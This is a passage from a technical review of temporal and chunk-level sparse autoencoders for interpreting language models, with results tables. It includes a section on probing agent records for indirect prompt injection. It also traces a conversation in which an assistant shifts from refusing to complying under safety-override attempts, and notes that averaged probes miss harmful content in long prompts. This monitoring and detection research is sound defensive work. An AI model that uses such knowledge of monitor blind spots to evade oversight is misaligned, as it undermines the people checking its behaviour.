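Most of the learned memories are very short. On Pythia-160m, the median rate was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44. Among the example features listed for Gemma 2 2B, the slowest was one for cosmology, at 0.92.

We can compare such a memory with a window of tokens by how well each averages out noise. If the noise is independent across tokens, a state with rate $\lambda$ reduces it as much as a plain average over $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ tokens.

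| Rate | Where it occurs | State left after 1 token | State left after 50 tokens | Equivalent plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | median, Pythia-160m | 13% | 0% | 1.3 tokens |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160m | 44% | 0% | 2.6 tokens |
| 0.92 | cosmology feature, Gemma 2 2B | 92% | 1–2% | 24 tokens |
| 0.999 | highest rate allowed | 99.9% | 95% | 2,000 tokens |

When Luo and colleagues lengthened the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens, the median rate rose only from 0.122 to 0.151, so short training texts do not explain the low rates. The starting value of the rates also made little difference. When all the features had to share one rate, it settled at 0.04, which gives the features almost no memory.

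The rates did increase with model size. The median was 0.34 on Pythia-12B. Across ten models from three families, the rank correlation between size and median rate was 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity for tracking long contexts, but they haven't tested this.

Three of the five Pythia features given as examples of the slowest 1% have rates of 0.37 or 0.38, even though the 95th percentile reported for that model is higher. This may be because the examples and the percentiles come from different training runs.

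The form of the memory may also keep the rates low. A state shrinks by the same fraction at every token, but the lingering signal in natural documents drops quickly at first and then fades very slowly, so no single rate can fit both phases. Because the early phase is stronger, it probably affects the reconstruction error more, and therefore the rate.

### Reconstruction and labels

Persistent SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as other SAEs. Luo and colleagues trained each kind with 16,384 features and about 20 active per token, on half a billion tokens. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

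| Method | Variance explained | Variance explained by the 20 strongest values | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| T-SAE | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| TFA | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The third column matters because a Persistent SAE's decoder can use far more than 20 values. The SAE's state has about 560 nonzero entries per token, most of them small remnants of earlier firings. When limited to the 20 strongest entries, the Persistent SAE falls slightly behind BatchTopK but stays level with the Matryoshka SAE.

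TFA did noticeably worse than in its designers' experiments, perhaps partly because they trained it on twice as many activations.

The interpretability score for the Persistent SAE hides a difference between fast and slow features. The half of the dictionary with the lowest rates scored 0.89, and the 1% with the highest rates scored 0.79. But this test measures whether a description predicts where a feature fires, not where its state is high. A feature that updates its record of the topic at commas would score badly even if the record were accurate. Testing whether descriptions predict the states would be more relevant to document-level context.

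The labels of individual slow features are encouraging and include weather and climate, high-performance cars, and ethnic conflict. The fast examples include the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." and the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Luo and colleagues chose these from features with scores above 0.85, so the examples don't represent the slow group as a whole.

### Can the slow features identify the subject?

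The best evidence for Persistent SAEs comes from a probing test on exam questions. Luo and colleagues joined segments from different subjects and trained a linear probe to name the subject at each token. They gave the probe either a small share of the features or all of them. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Features from Gemma 2 2B | Order of selection | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features | Variance explained |
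|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | random | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, with a running average at rate 0.9 | random | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| BatchTopK, with rates learned afterwards | slowest first | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Persistent SAE | random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The slowest 1% of a Persistent SAE's features, about 164 of them, carry nearly as much information about a text's subject as the whole dictionary. Finding them requires no labelled texts, which is an advance because document-level features are otherwise hard to find among thousands of others. Adding memory to a finished SAE didn't have the same effect, even with a separate learned rate for each feature. Training the features and their rates together must therefore have changed what the slow features respond to.

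With all the features available, the running average identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE, scoring 0.91 against 0.83. It ruins the reconstruction, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the subject. With the Persistent SAE, however, the researcher knows which features to look at.

The baselines might also have done better if their features had been selected in a different order. Luo and colleagues had already measured how long the signal along each ordinary feature's direction lasts, and could have ranked the BatchTopK features by that instead of ordering them at random.

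Even the slow features seem to represent the subject jointly. For each feature, Luo and colleagues found the eight others that fired within 16 tokens of it most often relative to chance. They then followed a passage with a new document, on either the same subject or a different one. The eight related features were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller difference. A researcher looking for a single genetics feature might therefore do better to look for a group of related features.

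Luo and colleagues extended the context correction so that a past feature could also add the directions of other features. Adding the directions most similar to its own improved reconstruction more than adding those of its partners. Past features therefore seem to contribute to the next activation mainly along their own directions, which supports giving each feature a separate memory.

### Monitoring for injected instructions

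Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features could help monitor AI agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or tool output that an agent reads. The agent may act on them much later, so a monitor needs to keep a record that they were there.

The test used records of Llama 3.3 70B working on banking, travel and office tasks. It included only failed injection attacks, so the monitor couldn't rely on an obviously malicious action. A smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, read each record. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations or SAE features at the end of the untrusted text, then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best at first, but their performance fell towards chance at longer distances, where the slow features kept a clearer signal.

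Stored memory can explain little of this unless some features have much higher rates than the examples. At a rate of 0.92, almost none of a state remains after 350 tokens, and even at 0.99, only 3% does. The slow features must have kept firing mostly because Gemma's own activations still contained traces of the injection. Luo and colleagues mention both sources but don't separate them. Setting the states to zero at the end of the untrusted text would show how much each contributes.

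In a causal test, they also asked Gemma whether to flag the record, and moved the model's activation at the end of the question along a direction built from the 128 features that mattered most to the probe. The direction from slow features shifted the answer towards "yes" the most at every distance. Directions from the baseline SAEs had small or negative effects.

This is evidence that the slow features' directions affect Gemma's judgement. It doesn't show that the memory matters, because Gemma never receives the SAE's states and the intervention used only decoder directions. It also doesn't show any effect on the agent that originally read the injected text.

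### One code for several tokens

A crosscoder extends features over a group of activations instead of carrying them forward. Anthropic (2024) introduced crosscoders as a way to find features shared by several layers, or even by several models. The same construction can join neighbouring tokens. For a window of $L$ tokens starting at position $t$, it becomes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s=0}^{L-1} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(s)}\, x_{t+s} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+s} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)} .$$

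Here $\sigma$ keeps only a few features active. The whole window has one code $z$, but each position has its own encoder and decoder matrices. A feature can therefore have a different direction at each position, so it can represent an ordered pattern as well as a constant property.

In the slot example, a topic feature would save $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ units in a window of five tokens, while "pink" would save 2, so the topic would get a slot without any special rule in its favour. If windows can start at any token, "pink" would also, unlike the topic, need a separate feature for each of its five possible positions, because one code can't otherwise specify the word's position to the decoder.

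The same need for copies could fill the dictionary with features that are each tied to one position. *fmxcoders* (2026) found a similar fault in crosscoders that span several layers. On average, only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature fired, although its decoder weights were spread evenly over all the layers. Features tied to particular layers mostly detected surface patterns such as digits, while those that drew on several layers detected concepts such as US states. A revised design recovered 3 to 13 times as many semantically coherent features.

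If temporal crosscoders behave the same way, many of their features would be ordinary token features that take more compute. To check, one would have to remove one position at a time from the encoder's input and see whether the feature still fired, because one couldn't tell from the decoder weights.

### TempBench and backtracking

*Crosscoding Through Time*, listed for ICML 2026, introduces temporal crosscoders and TempBench, a set of tests for structure across tokens. TempBench has two synthetic settings and four real-world ones. Synthetic data let a researcher build in a pattern of known length and check whether the dictionary recovers it.

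Temporal crosscoders beat both ordinary SAEs and earlier temporal methods in the two synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones, more than any other method did. They are a promising addition to the existing methods, but not a replacement for them, because they did not win in the other two real settings.

Temporal crosscoders detected backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. The practical value of the 40% gain depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 5% to 7% and a rise from 50% to 70% are both 40% gains.

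Backtracking suits a feature that reads a window of tokens, because the evidence for it extends over several tokens. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained crosscoders jointly on a reasoning model and its base version, examined activations just before the word "wait", and found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of that word. A window could combine this early signal with the word itself and the revision that follows.

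Longer windows don't remove the problem of cue words. A feature that covers several tokens could respond to "Wait, but" or "Let me check" as a fixed phrase, and would still detect more backtracking than a feature for "wait" alone. The paraphrase test that Ma and colleagues used on ordinary features would help identify such features.

Inducing backtracking is weaker evidence. Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a single steering direction from a base model's activations. It made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. One direction can therefore trigger the behaviour in a model that has already learned it, whether or not the feature covers several tokens.

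### Documents longer than the memory

A Persistent SAE has far fewer parameters than a temporal crosscoder or TFA. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary SAE with 16,384 features has 75.5 million parameters, and memory adds one parameter per feature. A temporal crosscoder of the same width would need about 378 million for a window of five tokens and 755 million for ten, because each position has its own matrices. TFA has about 1.1 billion, mostly in its attention module.

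In return, the crosscoder can represent order. A Persistent SAE adds the same direction whenever a feature fires and reflects order only in how much the feature has faded, so it couldn't give a feature one direction for a mistaken step and another for its correction.

Both designs can lose the exact position of a change, because a state rises and fades gradually and a crosscoder's code describes a whole window of tokens. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) measured a comparable loss in image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. A separate SAE for each step located a change with an accuracy of 0.63, while two designs whose features covered all the steps reached 0.35 and 0.31. Steps in image generation aren't tokens, but the loss would have the same cause.

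Both designs can use context from beyond their memory or window only if the language model has carried it forward. Suppose a 2,000-token letter identifies its writer only in the heading. By the end of the letter, a state with a rate of 0.92 contains almost nothing from the heading, and a five-token window doesn't include it. A feature for the writer can fire there only if attention has carried the information into the later activations. If it has, both designs can combine weak traces of it from several tokens, which a per-token SAE can't do.

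*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports scattered firing, which is a harder case. If a model clearly marks a topic only once every 40 tokens, a window of five tokens contains a mark about one time in eight, and a state with a retention rate of 0.92 per token falls to about 4% of its peak before the next mark. A rate of 0.99 would keep 67%, but the state would then take about 70 tokens to decay by half after the topic changed.

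## Averaging a conversation turn before encoding it

If a topic shows up clearly in a language model's activations only once every 40 tokens, a short window will usually miss it, but the average activation over a 200-token reply includes all five occurrences. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson train an SAE on these averages. Each turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, gets one vector and one set of active features, regardless of its length.

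Averaging was meant to reduce the number of activations researchers have to interpret. Researchers who study a worrying transcript often start with the features active in it, and even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026).

### Why averaging favours lasting information

The method changes only the SAE's input. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, the SAE reconstructs the average activation:

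$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose each activation is the sum of a part $c$ that the whole turn shares and a part $e_t$ that varies from token to token, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the varying parts are independent, then over $n$ tokens

$$\bar{x} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

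Averaging 100 tokens therefore cuts the token-level variance to a hundredth and leaves $c$ unchanged. In the slot example, the topic had a strength of about 0.7 on all 200 tokens, and "pink" had a strength of about 1.4 where it occurred. If "pink" occurs once, its strength in the average over those 200 tokens is 0.007, while the topic's is still 0.7. The topic feature now reduces the error by 0.5 units, and the "pink" feature reduces it by 0.00005.

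After averaging, a feature active on a fifth of the tokens keeps a fifth of its strength, whether those tokens are scattered or consecutive. This is the main difference from the T-SAE, whose contrastive loss penalises scattered firing.

Real activations are correlated from one token to the next, so the variance falls more slowly. If $e_t$ stayed the same for ten tokens at a time, 100 tokens would contain only ten independent values, and averaging would cut the variance to a tenth. Information about a sentence therefore survives better than information about a word. Surface details that recur throughout the turn, such as bullet points or capital letters, can survive too. Wang and colleagues object to reconstructing an average because the SAE still has to reproduce any wording or formatting left in it.

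*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) provides some independent evidence about what information averaging activations preserves. On Qwen2.5-14B, a classifier for banking texts was right 85.4% of the time with averaged activations and 34.5% with the last token's activation. The last token's activation did better for predicting the next token, at 91.0% compared with 53.9% for the average.

### Reconstructing averages and single tokens

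Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active. The main SAEs used activations from layer 19, about 70% of the way through the model, and only from the assistant's turns, which average about 168 tokens. A per-token SAE produces about 21,500 nonzero values for a turn of that length, compared with about 128 for a turn-averaged SAE.

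The next table gives the squared error divided by the average squared length of the vectors, so lower is better. The nested and decoupled SAEs combine turn-level and token-level features.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half the features turn-level | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, a quarter turn-level | 0.120 | 0.169 |
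| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The per-token SAE does badly on averaged activations because they differ from the single-token activations it was trained on. An average contains a little of every feature that fired anywhere in the turn. There may be thousands of these, many too weak to pass the encoder's threshold, while the SAE normally uses about 128. Its features can still represent the average. Encoding every token separately and averaging the reconstructions would give a squared error no larger than the average error on the individual tokens, but it would use far more than 128 features.

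The turn-averaged SAE does even worse on single tokens. Its error is 1.799, which is higher than the error of 1 it would get by always outputting zeros.

The 0.097 comes from a more lenient measure than FVE, one that counts any constant shared by all turns as something the SAE has reconstructed. If, for example, the shared constant made up 80% of the squared length of turn averages, an SAE that always output that constant would have an error of 0.2. An error of 0.097 would then mean that the SAE explained only about half of the variance.

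### Decoupled and nested SAEs

The decoupled model keeps the token-level detail by splitting each activation into the turn's average and the difference from it:

$$x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x}) .$$

One SAE encodes $\bar{x}$ once per turn, and another encodes $x_t - \bar{x}$ at every token. The reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. In the slot example, this corresponds to stating the topic once for the whole passage.

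The decoupled model's error on single tokens is noticeably higher than the per-token SAE's, partly because of how Der and colleagues counted the budget. They gave each of its two SAEs 64 active features, so that 128 would contribute to every token. But the turn-level features are the same for the whole turn, so on a 168-token turn the decoupled model uses about 10,800 values, half as many as the per-token SAE. With the same total as the per-token SAE, it could have used nearly 128 token-level features per token.

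Its other drawback, which is harder to fix, is that researchers can't trace influence between turn-level and token-level features. Adding the same vector to every activation in a turn shifts the average but doesn't change how each activation differs from it. Removing a turn-level feature therefore leaves the token-level SAE's input unchanged.

The nested SAE uses one encoder and one decoder for both jobs:

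$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}_{1:h} \rVert_2^2 .$$

All the features help reconstruct each token, and the first $h$ must also reconstruct the turn's average on their own. This is close to the Matryoshka loss, with the average as the target for the first group. With $\alpha = 1$ and half the features in that group, the nested SAE reconstructed tokens almost as well as the per-token SAE.

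However, Der and colleagues encoded one token at a time with the nested SAE and then combined the results. The loss doesn't force a turn-level feature to fire on every token of its turn, so stronger token-specific features can still take its place among the active features.

### A wrong answer to a number puzzle

In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The assistant answered 95, but the right answer is 88.

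Der and colleagues compared the active features of the three SAEs. For the per-token and nested SAEs, they summed each feature's activations over the turn and kept the 128 features with the highest totals. Claude had described each feature based on its 25 strongest examples.

The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles that exclude a digit and one for confidently stating incorrect numerical facts. The per-token features described digit sums, place values and arithmetic, but none described an error. The nested SAE also had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles.

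A feature that detects wrong answers would be a real advance on one that detects digits, but the labels may be overstated. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, the strongest examples for a feature that detects the puzzles themselves would mostly contain wrong answers, and Claude could easily label it a feature for wrong answers. One of those examples includes the claim that 99 can be written without the digit 9.

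Averaging makes this explanation more likely. The activations before "95" would be the same if the answer were "88", so only the last few tokens of a short sentence can reflect the mistake. The error would have to change those activations a lot to affect the average much. Running the same sentence with "88" would show whether the feature responds to the error or to the puzzle. The broader feature for incorrect facts is harder to dismiss, because its strongest examples include a different kind of mistake, the claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100.

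Der and colleagues found this example by browsing 316,000 held-out turns for clear contrasts, so it shows what the method can find but not how often. They also chose an outline for a blog post on car safety. The turn-averaged features covered cars, regulation and the outline format. The per-token list included features for the outline format and the word "design", but none for cars. A per-token feature for cars may still exist, since the list included only the 128 features with the highest totals.

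### Documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens

An average has the same number of entries no matter how many tokens go into it, so the same SAE can encode a whole document. Der and colleagues tried this on documents from LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding, treating each document as a single turn. The documents were 24,000 to 32,000 tokens long, about 150 times the length of an average training turn.

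For an investment report of 26,920 tokens, both SAEs found features for financial advice and shares, but only the turn-averaged SAE found one for macroeconomics. For a 30,023-token research paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged features included computer graphics, programming and academic writing, while the per-token features did not include computer graphics.

These two documents came from a pool of about 50. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Der and colleagues include deep learning and video games among the aspects of the grass paper that the turn-averaged features identified. The paper's method, which draws each blade of grass as a separate object, is clearly useful for games but has no obvious connection to deep learning. Deep learning was also listed for the per-token SAE's features, so averaging alone doesn't explain the doubtful label.

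Whether averaging works on a long document probably depends more on its variety than on its length. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a relevant result about text embeddings. Take $k$ sentence vectors of length one, and let $C_{\mathrm{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two of them. The average distance between a sentence and the mean of all the sentences is then

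$$C_{\mathrm{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\mathrm{pair}}} .$$

This distance is only 0.09 for ten similar sentences with $C_{\mathrm{pair}} = 0.2$, but 0.47 for ten varied ones with $C_{\mathrm{pair}} = 0.8$. Increasing the number of equally varied sentences to a hundred raises it only to 0.54. The same geometry applies to activations scaled to length one, so the average should be useful for a long paper on a single subject but might not be for a much shorter record of an assistant switching between unrelated tasks.

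### Identifying a text and describing it

Der and colleagues also compared the SAEs on 2,000 held-out turns, and got opposite results depending on the task.

The first task tested discrimination by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 descriptions of a turn's active features, from which it had to pick the right turn out of ten candidates. The second tested coverage. Claude summarised each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, structure, intended audience and certainty. Claude then compared two lists of features against this summary and chose the list that described the turn more completely. For the per-token and nested SAEs, Der and colleagues tried both the sum and the maximum of each feature's activation over the turn.

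| Features | Right turn identified | Coverage comparisons won | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

Both results follow from the information each method preserves. Maximum pooling preserves rare words, and one rare word is often enough to pick one text out of ten. Averaging loses most rare words but keeps properties that many texts share, such as a formal tone or the use of a numbered list. These properties make a description more complete without singling out one text.

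The 87.9% is an average over four opponents, including the nested maximum, which lost nearly every comparison. Against the strongest opponent, maximum-pooled token features, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. The size of this advantage is uncertain. The appendix gives 74.8% for what it describes as the same judge, and Anthropic reports 77% for a comparison between turn-averaged and per-token features. When Der and colleagues supplied the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the figure fell to 50.6%, no better than chance, and they consider that version of the judge unreliable. Another model, Haiku 4.5, preferred the turn-averaged features in both versions, 84.4% of the time with the start supplied and 67.8% without.

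The last column in the table uses text embeddings instead of a judge to compare the feature descriptions with the fields of the summary. Turn-averaged features came first here too, as they did when Sonnet ranked all five lists together, but the gaps are small.

All these coverage results depend on Claude's descriptions of the features, and Claude saw different inputs for each type. For turn-averaged features, it saw whole turns, each with a single activation value, which encourages descriptions of whole responses. For per-token features, it saw text with the active tokens highlighted, which encourages descriptions of words. Because the 24 fields describe whole responses, turn-averaged features could score higher on coverage even if a per-token feature fired on exactly the same turns.

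The nested SAE gives some reason to take this seriously. About 99% of the features on its list came from the turn-level group, but Claude had described them from highlighted tokens, and they did worse with the judge than ordinary token features. This could also be because the turn-level group had half as many features, or because Der and colleagues encoded tokens instead of averages. Describing the per-token features again from whole turns would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the training.

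Both kinds of SAE could find features for a chosen behaviour. Der and colleagues took responses from models instructed either to show a trait or to avoid it, then looked for features that were much more active on the responses meant to show it. For a poetic style, nearly all of the top ten features from each SAE concerned poetry or ornate writing. For making up facts, the top turn-averaged feature was about declining to predict uncertain events, which sounds closer to the opposite. Der and colleagues did not measure which SAE did better overall.

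In that search, one turn-averaged feature, labeled as role-playing evil personas, was active on 19.6% of held-out turns. It seems unlikely that a fifth of ordinary chatbot replies involve evil personas, so the label probably describes only the feature's strongest activations.

### Tracing influence between turns

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which estimate how the features active in a model influence one another and the model's output. Each node is an active feature, and the weight of each connection estimates how much one feature contributes to another.

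In a standard graph, a feature has a separate node for every token where it is active. Der and colleagues give it one node per turn at each layer. For a conversation of 250 tokens in ten turns, with four layers and 128 active features per layer, this reduces about 128,000 possible nodes to about 5,000. The smaller size doesn't depend entirely on the SAE, because they also combined per-token features into one node per turn in their comparisons.

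For a turn-averaged feature $A$ with activation $a_A$, the weight of its connection to a later feature $B$ is

$$W_{A \to B} = a_A \cdot \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \hat{d}_A^{\top} g_t .$$

Here $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction of $A$, and $g_t$ measures how quickly the average input to $B$ changes with the activation at token $t$. The weight is a linear estimate, so it leaves out effects that aren't proportional to the size of the change.

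The multi-layer SAEs for these graphs needed training on both user and assistant turns, because those trained only on assistant turns had errors 1.5 to 3 times as large on user turns.

As a first test, Der and colleagues wrote instructions in 12 paragraphs and asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. With turn-averaged features, the target paragraph's share of the influence was higher for all eight questions than for a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The other SAEs gave almost the same increases. This suggests that turn-level graphs can point to relevant text, but it is not a reason to prefer turn-averaged features.

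They then traced a 14-turn conversation in which the assistant moved from refusing, to complying, to repeating itself. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections. Automatic pruning left about 1,300 nodes, and they assembled a smaller graph from these by hand. The smaller graph linked safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and that feature to the repetitive output.

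The graph built from per-token features had no feature for such attempts and led instead to features for chemical names and JSON. But the per-token SAE at layer 19, used in the search for behaviours, had features for chatbots tricked into dropping their safety rules. The absence of such features here is therefore better explained by the SAEs and layers used in this example than by a general limit of token features.

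To check the weights, Der and colleagues added a unit vector along the first feature's direction at every token in its turn and measured the change in the second feature. They did this for the 40 strongest connections between layers in each of 300 conversations. The change almost always had the same sign as the weight. Per-token features had the strongest rank correlation between the weights and the measured changes, and nested features had the strongest linear correlation. Turn-averaged features had weaker correlations on both measures.

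Der and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the token-level detail that averaging discards. The test may also lower the correlations. Each connection's weight is multiplied by the feature's activation and divided by the length of the turn, but the intervention adds the same unit vector at every token regardless of either. Two connections with the same measured effect can therefore have different weights, even if the linear estimate is perfect.

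Turn-averaged features also scored lowest of all the SAEs on two measures of how much of the model's computation the graph accounts for. The first is the share of each node's input that comes from known features, and the second is the share of paths through the graph that avoid unexplained error. Nested features scored highest on both, so the nested SAE is the better choice for tracing causes, despite its poor coverage scores.

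### Short events and the order of events

The averaging that removes the word "pink" also removes brief but important events. If a 2,000-token reply contains 20 tokens of dangerous advice, that advice makes up only 1% of the average.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this can be for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averaged a linear score over all tokens, which is the same as applying the probe to the average activation. It missed 13.69% of harmful requests in short prompts, but 99.13% of those in very long prompts of mostly computer code. Using the highest value of a moving average of the scores instead reduced misses in long prompts to 1.73%, but raised false alarms on ordinary long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

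An SAE could do better than this probe if it had a feature sensitive enough to detect a faint trace in the average. But the SAE uses only about 128 features to encode the average, so this feature would have to be among them, along with the features for everything else in the text. If a model stores its summary of a passage at a few full stops, that summary would also be faint, because the average gives those tokens no extra weight.

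An average also doesn't show when something happened within the turn. A reply that refuses and then complies could have nearly the same features as one that complies and then refuses. The two averages would differ somewhat, because attention lets each activation reflect the text before it, but the features don't indicate which part came first. The full-turn average is also available only after the turn ends, so it is less useful for stopping a harmful reply midway.

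Splitting a long turn into shorter spans would reduce all these problems, and the method allows spans of any length. But each average would then retain more token-level variation, and there would be more features to read.

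## Encoding whole passages and predicting the neighbouring passage

Wang and colleagues' chunk-level SAEs encode the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Averages over shorter spans retain more information about the wording. To try to remove this information, they had one SAE predict the average of the neighbouring span instead of reconstructing its own.

### Three targets for the same average

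Let $A$ and $B$ be adjacent spans of one document, with average activations $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and let $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ be the SAE's output when it encodes $\mu_A$. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives, as the turn-averaged SAE does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_A\, \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2 .$$

Cross-Chunk uses each span to predict the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\Big[\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\Big].$$

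Joint-Chunk does both with a single sparse code. All 65,536 features help reconstruct the span, while the first 32,768 must also predict the neighbour without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right].$$

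Here $b_{\text{self}}$ and $b_{\text{partner}}$ are the errors from guessing a constant for each target, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. In the main comparisons $\alpha$ is 0.25, so reconstruction gets 80% of the weight. All three losses also have a small term that revives unused features.

Suppose the snapdragon question comes just before another genetics question, about wrinkled peas. Mean-Chunk has to reproduce the first question's average activation, including whatever "snapdragon" and "pink" contribute to it. Cross-Chunk has to predict the pea question's average activation from the first question, and the contribution of those two words helps little with that.

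### Why wording survives in an average

In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) point out that averaging can't distinguish a feature that is moderately active throughout a sentence from one that occasionally spikes. A word that is frequent or very strongly represented will affect the average.

That trace is small but can still be worth encoding. Suppose a 200-token story names its hero 20 times, at a strength of 1.4 each time. The name then has a strength of 0.14 in the average, so a feature for it reduces the error by 0.02 units, compared with 0.5 for the topic. Mean-Chunk encodes the topic first, but it can use 128 features for the passage, and few passages have that many topics, tones and formats. The remaining features can reduce the error further only by encoding details such as the name.

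Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly shared words affect averaged activations in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. For "the cat chased the dog", the paraphrase might be "the dog fled from the cat" and the distractor "the dog chased the cat". A layer passes if its average activations for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 had failures at every depth, although later layers did better. Even models trained to compare meanings often failed when only an attribute or a relation changed. The effect is probably weaker for chunk-level SAEs, because each word has a smaller share of the average in a 200-token span than in these short texts.

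Predicting the neighbouring span favours features that persist from one span to the next. Suppose a feature's average strength in a span has variance $v$ across spans and correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring spans. Encoding the feature can reduce Mean-Chunk's error by $v$, but it can reduce the error of a linear prediction of the neighbour by at most $\rho^2 v$. This maximum is 81% of $v$ for a topic with a correlation of 0.9 and 1% for an incidental phrase with a correlation of 0.1.

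So Cross-Chunk favours whatever neighbouring spans share, even if it has little to do with meaning. A character's name, a program's indentation and a writer's frequent semicolons will all probably recur in the next span. The T-SAE's contrastive loss has the same limitation, but the T-SAE, unlike Cross-Chunk, must also reconstruct its own input, which is the activation at each token.

### The same text, but fewer vectors

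Wang and colleagues compared the three designs with a BatchTopK SAE and a T-SAE. All five used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a dictionary of 65,536 features with an average of 128 active, and the same billion tokens from the Pile. They tested every combination of span lengths from 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

Although the SAEs are matched in tokens, a token-level SAE gets a billion activations from this text, whereas a chunk-level SAE gets only about 5 million averages, from 2.5 million pairs of spans. For most comparisons, Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes over the span, which leaves many more features active than the 128 or so in a chunk-level code. Where a chunk-level SAE does better, it does so with fewer training examples and far fewer active features.

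They ran the language model on each span separately and restarted the position numbering. Otherwise attention would carry the wording of $A$ into the activations of $B$, and Cross-Chunk could lower its loss by encoding that wording. But the separation also removes context the model would normally have. A span from the middle of a letter contains no trace of the heading that identifies the writer, so no feature can capture how the model carries that information forward. The features describe what the span itself reveals about its document, which may be less than the model represents when it reads the document from the beginning. Training on spans from continuous text and comparing the resulting features would show how much this matters.

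### Fidelity on targets of different difficulty

Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in the averages it reconstructed. To allow for Cross-Chunk's harder task, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network without a sparse code to predict the neighbouring passage's average. This network explained 67.7% of the variance, and they divided the scores for neighbour prediction by that figure. Cross-Chunk performed nearly as well as the network.

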